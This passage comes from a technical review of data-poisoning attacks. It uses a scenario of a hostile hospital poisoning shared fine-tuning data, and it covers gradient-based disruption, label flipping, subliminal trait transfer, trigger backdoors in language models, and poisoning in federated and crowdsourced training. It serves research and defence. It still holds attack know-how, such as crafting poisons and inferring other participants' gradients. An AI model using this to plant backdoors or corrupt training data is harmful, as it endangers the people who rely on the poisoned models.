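MultiKrum stopped working against all three attacks when the poisons exceeded its tolerance. Below that level, it removed nearly all the poisons made for gradient ascent but almost none of those made for "little is enough". The poisons it missed didn't always do damage, however, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that MultiKrum made the model more robust overall, though slightly less accurate.

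The attacks also worked on a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but they were much less successful and needed more poisons. "Little is enough" only slowed its training, while gradient ascent and orthogonal gradients made it unusable at high enough poisoning rates. So Adam doesn't always keep a poisoned network usable, and the most effective attack on one architecture was the least effective on another.

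Bouaziz and colleagues compared poisons with any numerical values, poisons that were valid images, and poisons that stayed very close to a real picture. Each added restriction reduced the damage. The main results use valid images, which don't have to resemble anything, and the attacker may give them any label. A radiologist who checked the hospitals' pool would probably reject such pictures.

Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy instead of the last ones, also helped. It was only a partial remedy, because Bouaziz and colleagues were already using it when they found that 1% poisoned data significantly reduced test accuracy under SGD. The hospitals would also need validation scans that the attacker hadn't touched.

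These networks started from random weights, not from a public checkpoint, and the attacker's auxiliary data came from the same distribution as the victim's. In the journal version (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues call the result a "worst-case availability attack". The result shows that poisoning a small share of images can make a neural network unusable, but the attacker could correct for anything unexpected at the next step.

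### Changing only the labels

The attacker may not need to make pictures. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can only change labels on existing examples, as a dishonest labelling contractor could. For each picture they control, the attacker calculates which wrong label would turn the average gradient furthest from the clean one, then changes the labels that have the most effect. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that, for a linear classifier trained with plain averaging, no other choice of the same number of labels works better at that training step.

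On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, these label changes generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. For a fixed number of changes, an attacker often did better by choosing from a large pool of pictures than by changing most of the labels in a small one.

Changing labels can shift the gradient only by a limited amount. In a linear classifier, changing one label shifts that example's gradient by √2 times the length of its input. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi scaled every input to length 1, so changing 1% of the labels can shift the average gradient by at most 0.014, and changing 5% by at most 0.07. Their attacker can therefore cancel the clean gradient only when it is already small, which usually happens later in training. It can wait until then because it sees the current weights and training gradients throughout. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker also sees the weights but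 has to estimate the gradients from auxiliary data.

### Acting once, from the starting weights

The hostile hospital has to make its poisons before training begins. It knows the checkpoint, so the first step is the one it can predict best. Suppose the hospitals' new head has a single output and starts with all its weights at zero. It then gives every scan a 50% probability of pneumonia. If half the honest scans show pneumonia, the gradient for the head is

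$$g=\tfrac14\,(\mu_{\text{clear}}-\mu_{\text{pneumonia}})$$

where each μ is the average feature vector of the honest scans with that label. If half the poisons carry each label too, they can cancel this gradient at a rate of 1% only if their two averages are 99 times as far apart as the honest ones, in the opposite direction. As with gradient cancelling, the attacker has to estimate the honest averages from scans of their own. An outsider without any wouldn't know which direction separates pneumonia from clear lungs, so they couldn't aim the poisons even with perfect knowledge of the network.

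The new head is also only guessing at the first step, so there is no accuracy to destroy yet. Early interference therefore matters only if its effect lasts. Exact cancellation would seem to last indefinitely, because a combined gradient of zero leaves the network unchanged, and the poisons keep producing the same gradients. This would happen with a frozen extractor and full-batch training. The problem is then convex, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum, and the network would keep guessing.

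Training the whole network makes this standstill unstable. While the head is at zero, changing the extractor has no effect on the predictions, so the extractor's gradient is also zero. But the second derivatives of the loss, with the head's weights first and the extractor's second, have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}A & B\\ B^{\top} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix of this form always has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, unless B is zero. Some joint change to the head and the extractor therefore lowers the loss, for instance one that helps the network tell poisons from honest scans. To remove every such direction, the poisons would have to make B zero as well, by cancelling the effect of every extractor weight on every feature. Small differences between batches would normally push the network off this point and let it learn.

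Cancellation also works only on average when the hospitals train in small batches. Suppose they have 10,000 scans, including 100 poisons, and use batches of 64. Slightly more than half the batches contain no poison, and the network takes an ordinary step on each of them. The first ten batches contain about six poisons in total. The network first trains on the remaining 94 or so after its weights have changed, in some cases after more than 100 steps.

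By then the attacker's first-order approximation has become less accurate. A fixed poison can also lose its effect. Its gradient is proportional to the network's prediction error, so once the network has learned the poison's label, the poison barely changes the weights. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker avoids both problems by making new poisons for every batch.

The attacker could plan for later steps by fine-tuning a stand-in model on auxiliary data and making poisons that do harm at many points in its training, as MetaPoison did for a single prediction. But random differences in the head and data order could make the victim's training diverge from the stand-in's, even if the auxiliary data perfectly matched the fine-tuning data.

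In a small experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues tested how much damage a well-informed attacker can do in one training step. They trained a network on 1,000 two-coordinate points, labelled by whether exactly one coordinate exceeds 0.5. They then added copies of a single mislabelled point and trained for one more step. For the most harmful points they tried, accuracy fell close to guessing when the copies made up 10% of the data. However, the network had already learned the task, and they measured accuracy straight after the step, before any clean data could repair the damage. The hostile hospital can predict only the first step of fine-tuning, and thousands more may follow it.

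### The closest published tests

Bouaziz and colleagues leave several weaker attackers to future work, including those who can make poisons only a limited number of times, must estimate the victim's weights with a stand-in, or have different auxiliary data or none. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which an attacker disrupted the fine-tuning of a whole network using poisons made from the public checkpoint alone, so whether such an attack would work remains open. Two experiments from 2026 each test part of the problem.

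The closest work on fine-tuning is *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). It describes an attack on world models, which are networks that predict the result of an action so that a robot or other agent can plan. The attacker first looks for a harmful set of weights whose predictions stay close to the truth but lead the agent to plan badly. The attacker then selects the fine-tuning records that fit those weights worst and replaces their recorded outcomes so that the average gradient at the pre-trained weights points towards the harmful weights.

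Altering a small share of the records caused large drops in performance on a range of simulated control tasks, so poisons designed around the gradient at the starting weights can affect the outcome of fine-tuning. But the attacker in this experiment can read and edit the fine-tuning data, and also collects clean reference data from the same environment. Replacing an honest record removes its gradient as well as adding a harmful one, and the hostile hospital can't replace other hospitals' scans.

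The task may suit the attacker in other ways. A world model predicts a vector of numbers and trains on the squared error, so an outcome that is further from correct produces a larger gradient, whereas a classifier's error on one example can't exceed the difference between 0 and 1. The harmful weights also stay close to the clean model's, which may help calculations made at the start remain accurate. Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know the victim's exact weights or task but still edited the fine-tuning records.

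In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made their poisons only once. They exploited a weakness of ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input is negative for every training example, no gradient passes through the neuron and it may never recover, so an early attack could have a lasting effect. The attacker puts a local copy of the network into a state that favours dead neurons, then uses gradient inversion to make pictures whose gradients match those computed in that state. The victim starts from different random weights and shuffles the poisons into its data.

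Adding 200 poisons with the same label to 60,000 handwritten digits, a rate of 0.33%, lowered the test accuracy of most networks to about 86% to 88% after five epochs, compared with 96% after clean training. However, poisons labelled "9" made almost no difference by the end of training, and 2,000 poisons spread across all ten labels also left accuracy close to normal.

These poisons may not have disrupted learning in general. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a loss of 8 to 10 points roughly matches what would happen if the network stopped recognising one digit but still read the others well. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this from a general disruption. Li and colleagues also ran each condition only once and didn't compare their poisons with 200 random pictures carrying the same label. Their experiment also differs from the attack considered here, since their attacker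 knew the training data and their network was small and started from random weights.

The table compares what these attackers had with the strict case.

| | Victim starts from a pre-trained checkpoint | Attacker knows the starting weights | Attacker makes the poisons once | Attacker works without the private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouaziz and colleagues | no | yes, and all later ones | no | yes, with auxiliary data |
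| Hu and colleagues (world models) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Li and colleagues (dying neurons) | no | no | yes | no |
| Strict case | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Gradient-based poisons that an attacker makes only once have a longer record in targeted attacks than in disruption. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) used gradient matching to change the prediction for one chosen picture. Its poisons worked on networks that started from new random weights, so such poisons don't have to depend on one exact path through training. But changing one prediction is much easier than stopping a network from learning, so this result is only weak evidence that such poisons can disrupt fine-tuning.

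Other recent attackers have no access to the private data but change something other than the training data. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker simulates the unknown fine-tuning with different examples of the same task, then plants a backdoor in the checkpoint. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker has only a public feature extractor and alters the pictures that the finished model classifies. The hostile hospital in the strict case cannot change the checkpoint or those pictures.

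Developers can also calculate a limit on the damage without knowing which attack to expect. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a minimum accuracy that holds against any attacker within set limits, and applies this to medical fine-tuning. The model had learned three classes of retinal scan and then trained on a fourth, drusen, whose scans an attacker might have poisoned. The guarantee that fine-tuning wouldn't leave the model less accurate than before held up to about 500 slightly altered scans, or about 600 scans (20% of the drusen scans in each batch) if only the labels were wrong. Below these numbers, even an attacker who knew all the private data couldn't have made the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning, and a real attack might need many more poisons to do so. However, the guarantee covers only small changes to the scans, and the developers had pre-trained the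 model specifically to resist such changes, which may not be true of an ordinary public checkpoint.

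## Poisoned text and a common base model

The attacks on images relied on many small changes to pixels, but an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Suppose the hospitals also fine-tune a public language model to answer patients' questions. They train it on a shared pool of questions and answers, and the hostile hospital adds some pairs of its own.

### Searching for text or simply writing it

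A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and the attacker can calculate how to change that vector to make a poison more harmful. But the changed vector usually won't match any token on the list, so no text produces it. The attacker also can't check every possible text, because a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of just 20 tokens.

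An attacker can create poisoned text by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, adjusting the probabilities with gradients, and then sampling a text from them. The attack in *Winter Soldier* does this with the gradients of a pre-trained model. The sampled text may work less well than the probabilities did. Lu and colleagues' attack similarly lost most of its effect when they turned poisoned features into images.

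*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapted MetaPoison to text by searching over tokens instead of adjusting pixels. The attacker didn't know the victim's weights, so the attack averaged the gradients of several models with different random starts. But it still simulated training on the victim's clean data, as MetaPoison did.

Most attackers who poison text can skip the search, because they can write down the behaviour they want. The poison is a question followed by the answer the attacker wants the model to give, and anyone who contributes to a crowdsourced instruction dataset can supply such pairs. This explains why most studies of poisoned text plant a behaviour instead of ruining accuracy. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that the old division into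 targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't cover everything an attacker might want from generated text, such as a particular word or an insult. In their framework, a poisoned model should perform normally on clean inputs to avoid suspicion. They also note that many authors assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

### What shared starting weights guarantee

In subliminal learning, one language model picks up another's trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model is trained on them. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

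Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student will move towards the teacher's trait when it takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher, provided the student starts close enough to the teacher's starting weights. This is the theorem as Kitkana and Arora (2026) restate it in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

The argument is short if the student imitates the teacher by minimising squared error. Let both start at θ₀, and let Δ be the small step that gave the teacher its trait. For any input x, let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. The teacher's step changes its outputs on x by about JΔ. The student's first step towards those outputs is αJᵀJΔ, where α is its learning rate. Multiplying the two steps gives

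$$\Delta\cdot\big(\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta\big)\;=\;\alpha\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. The teacher moved in the direction that lowered its own training loss, so the student's step lowers that loss too, to a first approximation. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers, unless the teacher's step left its outputs on that input unchanged.

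For example, take a model with two weights, both starting at zero, whose output is the sum of each weight times its input. Suppose the teacher's weights change to (1, 1). On the input (1, 0), the teacher's output rises from 0 to 1, and a student trained to copy this output raises its first weight, which brings its weights closer to the teacher's. On the input (1, −1), the teacher's output is still 0, so copying it doesn't change the student's weights.

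If the models start from different weights, the student's step and the teacher's change in output depend on different derivatives (each model's own), so the product can have either sign. The student's training also has to correct every other difference between the two models, most of which are unrelated to the trait.

An attacker with the victim's checkpoint can meet the main condition without seeing any private data. They could train a copy of the checkpoint until it has the trait they want, then use it as the teacher. The theorem predicts the direction in which the victim would move on its first step of training to imitate that teacher. The prediction is less exact for text, because the student is trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's full outputs.

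### Beyond the first step

The theorem doesn't cover the thousands of steps that may follow. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as a local result that holds near the shared starting checkpoint, θ₀. As the teacher moves away from θ₀, it at first becomes easier to copy, because its outputs differ more from the checkpoint's. Beyond some distance, the student may recover less of the change, because the derivatives at θ₀ no longer describe the teacher well.

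To test longer training, Kitkana and Arora repeated one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher network to read digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit, but over 100 runs it read an average of 55% of the test digits correctly, with individual results from 26% to 76%. Guessing would score 10%.

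Kitkana and Arora also compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have taught it to read digits. The cosine between the two was positive at 78% of the steps but averaged only 0.0075, so the gradients were almost at right angles. Removing the part they had in common reduced accuracy to 10%. Gradient alignment, which Demontis and colleagues linked to the transfer of attacks, can therefore add up over many steps even when it is very slight.

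In that experiment, the student trained only on the teacher's outputs. Suppose instead that only 1% of the examples came from the teacher, and that clean gradients were as long as poisoned ones. An average cosine of about −0.00008 (0.0075 divided by 99) between the clean gradient and the trait's gradient would then cancel the poisons' effect on the trait. The clean data might oppose the trait that strongly, support it, or have no effect on it. We can't tell which from the theorem, because it includes no clean data.

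An attacker who wants to lower accuracy could use a teacher trained to give wrong answers. The theorem covers this case, since the teacher's training loss could reward errors, but the clean examples would push the model in almost exactly the opposite direction. If 1% of the examples are poisons and the cosine is the same 0.0075, the poisons' average gradient would have to be about 13,000 times as long as the clean one to cancel it, compared with 99 times for poisons aimed directly against it. The cosine comes from a small digit network and could be quite different in a language model, but the comparison suggests that imitating a bad teacher is an inefficient way to disrupt training.

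### Matched and unmatched language models

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In the setup it describes, a prompt makes the teacher favor cats, and the teacher's weights don't change. The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't strictly apply to these experiments.

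The effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' success rates fell to near zero when they trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o.

Later experiments found weak transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller test with two runs per student showed the same gap. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), small models also had a statistically significant effect on the preferences of models with different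 starting weights, training data or architectures.

These results count against the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are necessary. A common base still makes the effect much stronger when the text consists of numbers. The signal is also fragile, since earlier researchers destroyed it by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text.

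Whether the poisoning works also depends on how the victim fine-tunes. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named wolves in 9% of answers. With low-rank adaptation, the figure rose to 50% at rank 32 but only to 10% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning did not pass on the animal preferences they tested. Leaving out the standard instructions that had preceded every training example reduced the rank-32 figure to 13% at test time.

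In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found no effect from full fine-tuning in three language models. They also found none with plain gradient descent, even when the student fitted the numbers well, but the effect appeared reliably with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. The theorem describes plain gradient steps on all the weights, so it can only partly explain the effect in language models. A hostile hospital that knew the checkpoint would still need the other hospitals to choose a suitable optimiser, rank and prompt.

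### An effect that crosses model families

Draganov and colleagues showed that poisoned text can have a hidden influence even without a common base model. Their poisons are ordinary-looking answers to everyday instructions. A student model trained on them favours a particular person, country or religion, although the answers don't openly refer to it.

Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each generated poisoned text, and four student models trained on it. Nearly every combination made the student more likely to name the chosen subject as its favourite. For instance, Gemma-3's text influenced GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1's text promoting Stalin was ineffective. The next table shows how often three other students named the chosen subject after training on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3. Students trained on clean data never named it.

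| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The newer Gemma model wasn't consistently the easiest to influence, although the same developer made both it and the teacher. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many of the same associations in pre-training, so wording that one model connects with a subject affects another similarly. They haven't identified which features of the text are responsible. If they are right, the attacker needs a model with similar associations, which almost any large language model may have.

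The attacker therefore didn't need the victim's checkpoint. But the experiments based the poisons on instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. An attacker without the private data could probably also use public instructions if they were similar enough to the victim's.

Mixing in clean data weakened the effect. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and concluded that success depends on the share of poisons, not their number. An attacker who can supply only 2,000 examples would therefore have less influence on a larger dataset. Every training example in the main experiments was a poison, so the success rates don't apply to a hostile hospital that contributes 1% of the pool. The hospitals may also discover such a preference by questioning the finished model, if they ask about the right subject.

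### When the number of poisons matters more than the share

Adding clean data made little difference to backdoors that need a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that a trigger phrase after a harmful question would make it answer instead of refusing as it normally did. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

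They fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisons:

$$\text{success rate}\;\approx\;0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisons when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs only about four more poisons for a dataset a hundred times as large. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for larger datasets.

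A second experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and a backdoor that made the model answer in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Each setting had only one to three runs, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but a difference of a few dozen poisoned examples is small compared with a hundredfold change in dataset size.

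The learning rate had a much larger effect. On datasets of 1,000 examples, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who knows only the checkpoint may therefore be unable to tell whether 30 poisons will be enough.

These results are compatible with the calculation in which 1% poisons must push 99 times as hard as the clean data, because that calculation concerned an attacker who wants to cancel what the model learns from the clean examples. A backdoor adds a response to a phrase that never occurs in the clean examples, so training on them does little to remove it. This probably also explains why the results differ from those of Draganov and colleagues, whose main attack had no trigger. Clean answers to ordinary instructions can directly counteract a general change in how the model answers.

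Training on clean data after the poisoned data can still remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's training, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 further clean examples. Spreading the poisoned examples throughout the training data generally worked best for the attacker, and ordinary shuffling would spread the hostile hospital's examples in this way.

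The attacker in these experiments used no weights, gradients or examples of the victim's other data. They did ask the victim's model questions beforehand and kept only those it refused to answer. Anyone can do this with a public checkpoint, so the attacker here only needs to query the checkpoint.

### Ten poisons among a thousand examples

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested poisons that need no trigger because the task itself sets off the behaviour. For instance, a model might mention a particular country whenever it is asked for a poem. The researchers added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights.

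Sixteen versions of the attack were tested on each of the twelve models, using the poem-writing task. With the version that worked best on each model, the attack's success rate exceeded 70% on eleven models and reached 57% on the twelfth. The average over all models and versions was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without testing versions in advance. On two other writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. The unwanted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks.

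The models sometimes learned a rule instead of repeating the poisons. Ten poisons that mentioned seven different years led the models to mention 39 different years on average. But with people's names, the models mostly repeated two or three names from the poisons.

The clean data in this benchmark included no examples of the tasks under attack, so the ten poisons were the only examples that taught the model how to write a poem during fine-tuning. If the hospitals' pool already contained 500 clean answers about pneumonia, ten poisoned answers on the same subject would probably have less effect, because the model would also learn from the clean ones. Sun and colleagues didn't test this case.

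As with subliminal learning, the method of fine-tuning made a large difference. Across three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with low-rank adaptation of the attention layers and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poisons' effect by spreading it over many more weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues' experiments show that the learning rate can matter a lot, so the comparison doesn't establish that full fine-tuning itself protects a model.

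The attacker needed neither the checkpoint nor the clean data. Other language models helped write the poisons, and the same approach worked on five model families. Knowing the checkpoint might still help an attacker test versions of the attack on it and pick the best one, since the gap between the average and best results was wide.

### What happened to ordinary performance

Sun and colleagues also ran the poisoned models on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores differed from those of the original models by an average of 1.0 percentage point and never by more than 3.4 points. The poisoned model scored higher in 16 of 36 comparisons. They didn't run the same tests on models fine-tuned on only the clean examples, so they can't separate the effect of the poisons from that of fine-tuning. The results do show that the two together did little general damage.

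Souly and colleagues included a model fine-tuned without poison. Both fine-tuned models in the table were trained on 1,000 examples, and 100 of the poisoned model's examples were poisoned. Each score is the share of 100 questions the model answered correctly.

| Test | Original Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
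| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered every score, but the model fine-tuned with poisons did better than the one fine-tuned without them. Scores fell partly because the training data had no multiple-choice questions, and the models had trouble answering with a single letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned dataset preserved more ability because it was more varied. The test covered one poisoned model and a few hundred questions, so it isn't good evidence that poisons help. Still, comparing the poisoned model only with the original would have made damage from fine-tuning look like an effect of the poisons.

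Neither group was trying to lower these scores. Their results show that a few poisoned examples can plant a behaviour without disturbing the rest of a language model, but not how many it would take to disturb it on purpose. An attacker who wanted wrong answers to medical questions in general would have to contradict honest answers throughout the hospitals' pool, so the small number of examples that suffices for a backdoor is a poor guide to how many this attack would need.

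## Shared and outsourced training

So far the hostile hospital has put its examples into a shared pool and waited for the result. The hospitals could also collect examples from the public, exchange model updates while keeping their data on site, split the model across several machines, or pay someone else to train it. Each arrangement changes what an attacker can learn about the model and who might detect the poisoning.

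| Setting | Who sees the checkpoint | Who sees later weights | Who sees the data | Who can insert examples | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled dataset | Anyone who knows which public model it is | Whoever runs the training | Whoever manages the pool | Every contributor | The pool's manager, by reading the examples |
| Crowdsourced examples | Anyone who knows or guesses which model it is | The organiser | The organiser | Any member of the public | The organiser, by reading the examples |
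| Federated fine-tuning | Every participant | Every participant, after each round | Each participant sees only its own | Every participant | The server, but only from the updates |
| Training split across machines | Each operator sees at least its own part | Each operator sees its own part | The supplier and the operators at the two ends of the network | Whoever supplies the data | The supplier, though nobody watches the whole model |
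| Contractor | Contractor and client | The contractor, and the client at the end | Contractor and client | Both, and the client's own sources | The client, mostly by testing the finished model |
| Hosted service | The service, and others if the model is public | The service | Service and customer | Both, and the customer's own sources | Either can read the data, but only the service can examine the weights |

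The manager of a pooled dataset is in the best position to find poisons. They can read every example, ask a second radiologist to check the labels and compare one hospital's scans with another's.

### Examples from the public

Companies that fine-tune language models often collect examples from many people. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes several cases, including the chatbot Vicuna, which was trained on conversations that users had shared. Some companies also keep what people type into a hosted chatbot and train on it later.

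The attacker in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* is one of these users. They know the subject of the fine-tuning but not the base model, and they want the other contributors' questions. The attacker contributes ordinary questions with answers, and pairs each with a poisoned example in which the prompt asks for a question on the same topic and the reply is that same question. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to repeat its training questions when asked for a question on a topic. After the model's release, the attacker requests questions on about 400 topics and collects some 40,000 replies.

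The experiment fine-tuned four open models on 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. The attacker prepared the attack using a smaller model from another family and older public datasets. The table gives the share of the other contributors' mathematics questions that each model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | No poisons | Poisons submitted directly | Poisons sent through a hosted chatbot | Tampered checkpoint, no poisons |
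|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 2.96% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 2.50% | 0.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 3.49% | 2.30% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 2.75% | 2.22% |

For the larger Qwen model, direct submission raised the number of exposed questions from about 120 to about 425. But the attacker's questions came from the same dataset as the honest ones, and an outsider would not have such a close match. The increase was much smaller when the attacker could only type prompts into a hosted chatbot, which wrote the questions and answers that went into training. This smaller increase is probably the better guide to what an outsider could do.

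The last column comes from an older attack, in which the supplier of the base model tampers with it so that it leaks whatever it later learns. The contributor's 100 poisons exposed more questions than the supplier's tampering did on all four models, so an attacker doesn't always gain more from access to the weights before fine-tuning than from access to the data.

The company would have had trouble noticing the poisons, which had little effect on the models' ordinary performance. The best of four filters found only 39% of them, and nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. A language model that judged the quality of each example found 4%. These filters could examine the whole dataset, so access to the data does not guarantee that someone will recognise a poison.

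The result is weak evidence about disruption. Every model leaked some training questions without poisons, so an attacker who wants a model to repeat them is strengthening existing behavior and doesn't have to overcome what the model learns from the honest examples. The main experiments trained the models to predict both the questions and the answers. When training covered only the answers, the models leaked fewer questions, although the poisons still increased the leak in most cases.

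### Whether attackers can reach the data

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, reviewed attacks on language models and found that most assume, without enough justification, that the attacker can insert or change training data. They point out that the developers of the Llama models filter the text they take from the web and supervise the production of later training examples. Organisations usually collect their own fine-tuning data and, in fields such as healthcare, can restrict who can access it. Even if poisoned data gets in, later stages of training may weaken its effect.

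This objection is good when the attacker would have to break into a hospital's database. It is weaker when the attacker is a contributor, because a project that asks outsiders for examples has already given them access. The disagreement is then about how well someone checks the contributed examples, and the filter results above are not encouraging. The hospitals also cannot count on later training to weaken the poisons, since fine-tuning on the pool is the last stage before they use the software.

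He and colleagues are right that a study should explain how its poisons would reach the victim. An attack that needs to control 1% of a public chatbot's conversations is plausible if the company keeps them all. The same attack on a dataset that two radiologists assembled from their own archive needs a dishonest radiologist or a break-in. The attack's success rate in a laboratory doesn't measure how likely either is.

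### What a federated participant learns

In federated fine-tuning, a group of hospitals, for example, can keep their scans and send model updates to a server, which averages them. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that such projects mostly fine-tune an existing language model because the participants can't afford to train one from scratch. Many exchange only a small add-on, such as a LoRA module.

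A participant learns much that the strict attacker has to guess. The server sends out the new head or LoRA module, so its random starting values are no secret, and the updated weights follow after every round. The participant can even work out the clean gradient. Suppose hospital k has n_k examples out of N in total, and each hospital takes one plain gradient step per round with learning rate η. If g_k is the average gradient of hospital k's examples, the server produces

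$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,g_k$$

The hostile hospital, h, has both sets of weights and its own gradient. If it also knows N and η, it can solve for the average gradient of everyone else's examples:

$$g_{\text{others}}=\frac{N(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})/\eta-n_h\,g_h}{N-n_h}$$

This is only an approximation when hospitals take many steps between rounds. It also describes the round that has just ended, so the attacker's information is always slightly out of date. Even so, the strict attacker has no comparable information.

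The gradient is easier to obtain than the data behind it, and an attacker who only wants to oppose the clean gradient can do so without reconstructing the data. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) fine-tuned an image network to recognise ten kinds of simple drawing, and tested what someone could infer from the shared weights before and after one round. With five or ten participants, their method correctly recovered 75% of the label counts, while assuming equal numbers of each kind would have scored 80%. The method missed some kinds of drawing that the participants had, but never reported a kind they didn't have.

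### Hidden data and hidden poisons

Federated training protects the hospitals' scans by keeping them off the server, so the server can't check them for poisoned examples. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues that the server can't see how participants produce their updates because the system is designed to keep their data confidential. Some systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined update, so the server can't identify which hospital sent an unusual update.

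An honest hospital can also hold poisoned examples without knowing it, for instance if it collected them from an outside source. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a proposed defence for federated language models, addresses the problem that one participant's own data may not be enough to find them. If a hospital finds five odd examples in its files, they could be a coincidence. Comparing files would reveal whether ten hospitals all had the same five, but nobody is allowed to do that.

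Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the effects of poisoned data in shared training. They fine-tuned all of a small network, pre-trained on ImageNet, on 40,000 drawings, then froze its feature extractor. Ten participants, who held 12,310 other drawings between them, trained only the head for 50 rounds. Hostile participants altered their data but otherwise followed the training procedure.

In one attack, they relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they put a small white mark on a fifth of their drawings and labelled those as doughnuts, to make the mark a trigger. The table gives the share of circles and the share of marked drawings that the model classified as doughnuts.

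| Hostile participants | Circles relabelled | Circles misread | Accuracy | Drawings marked | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
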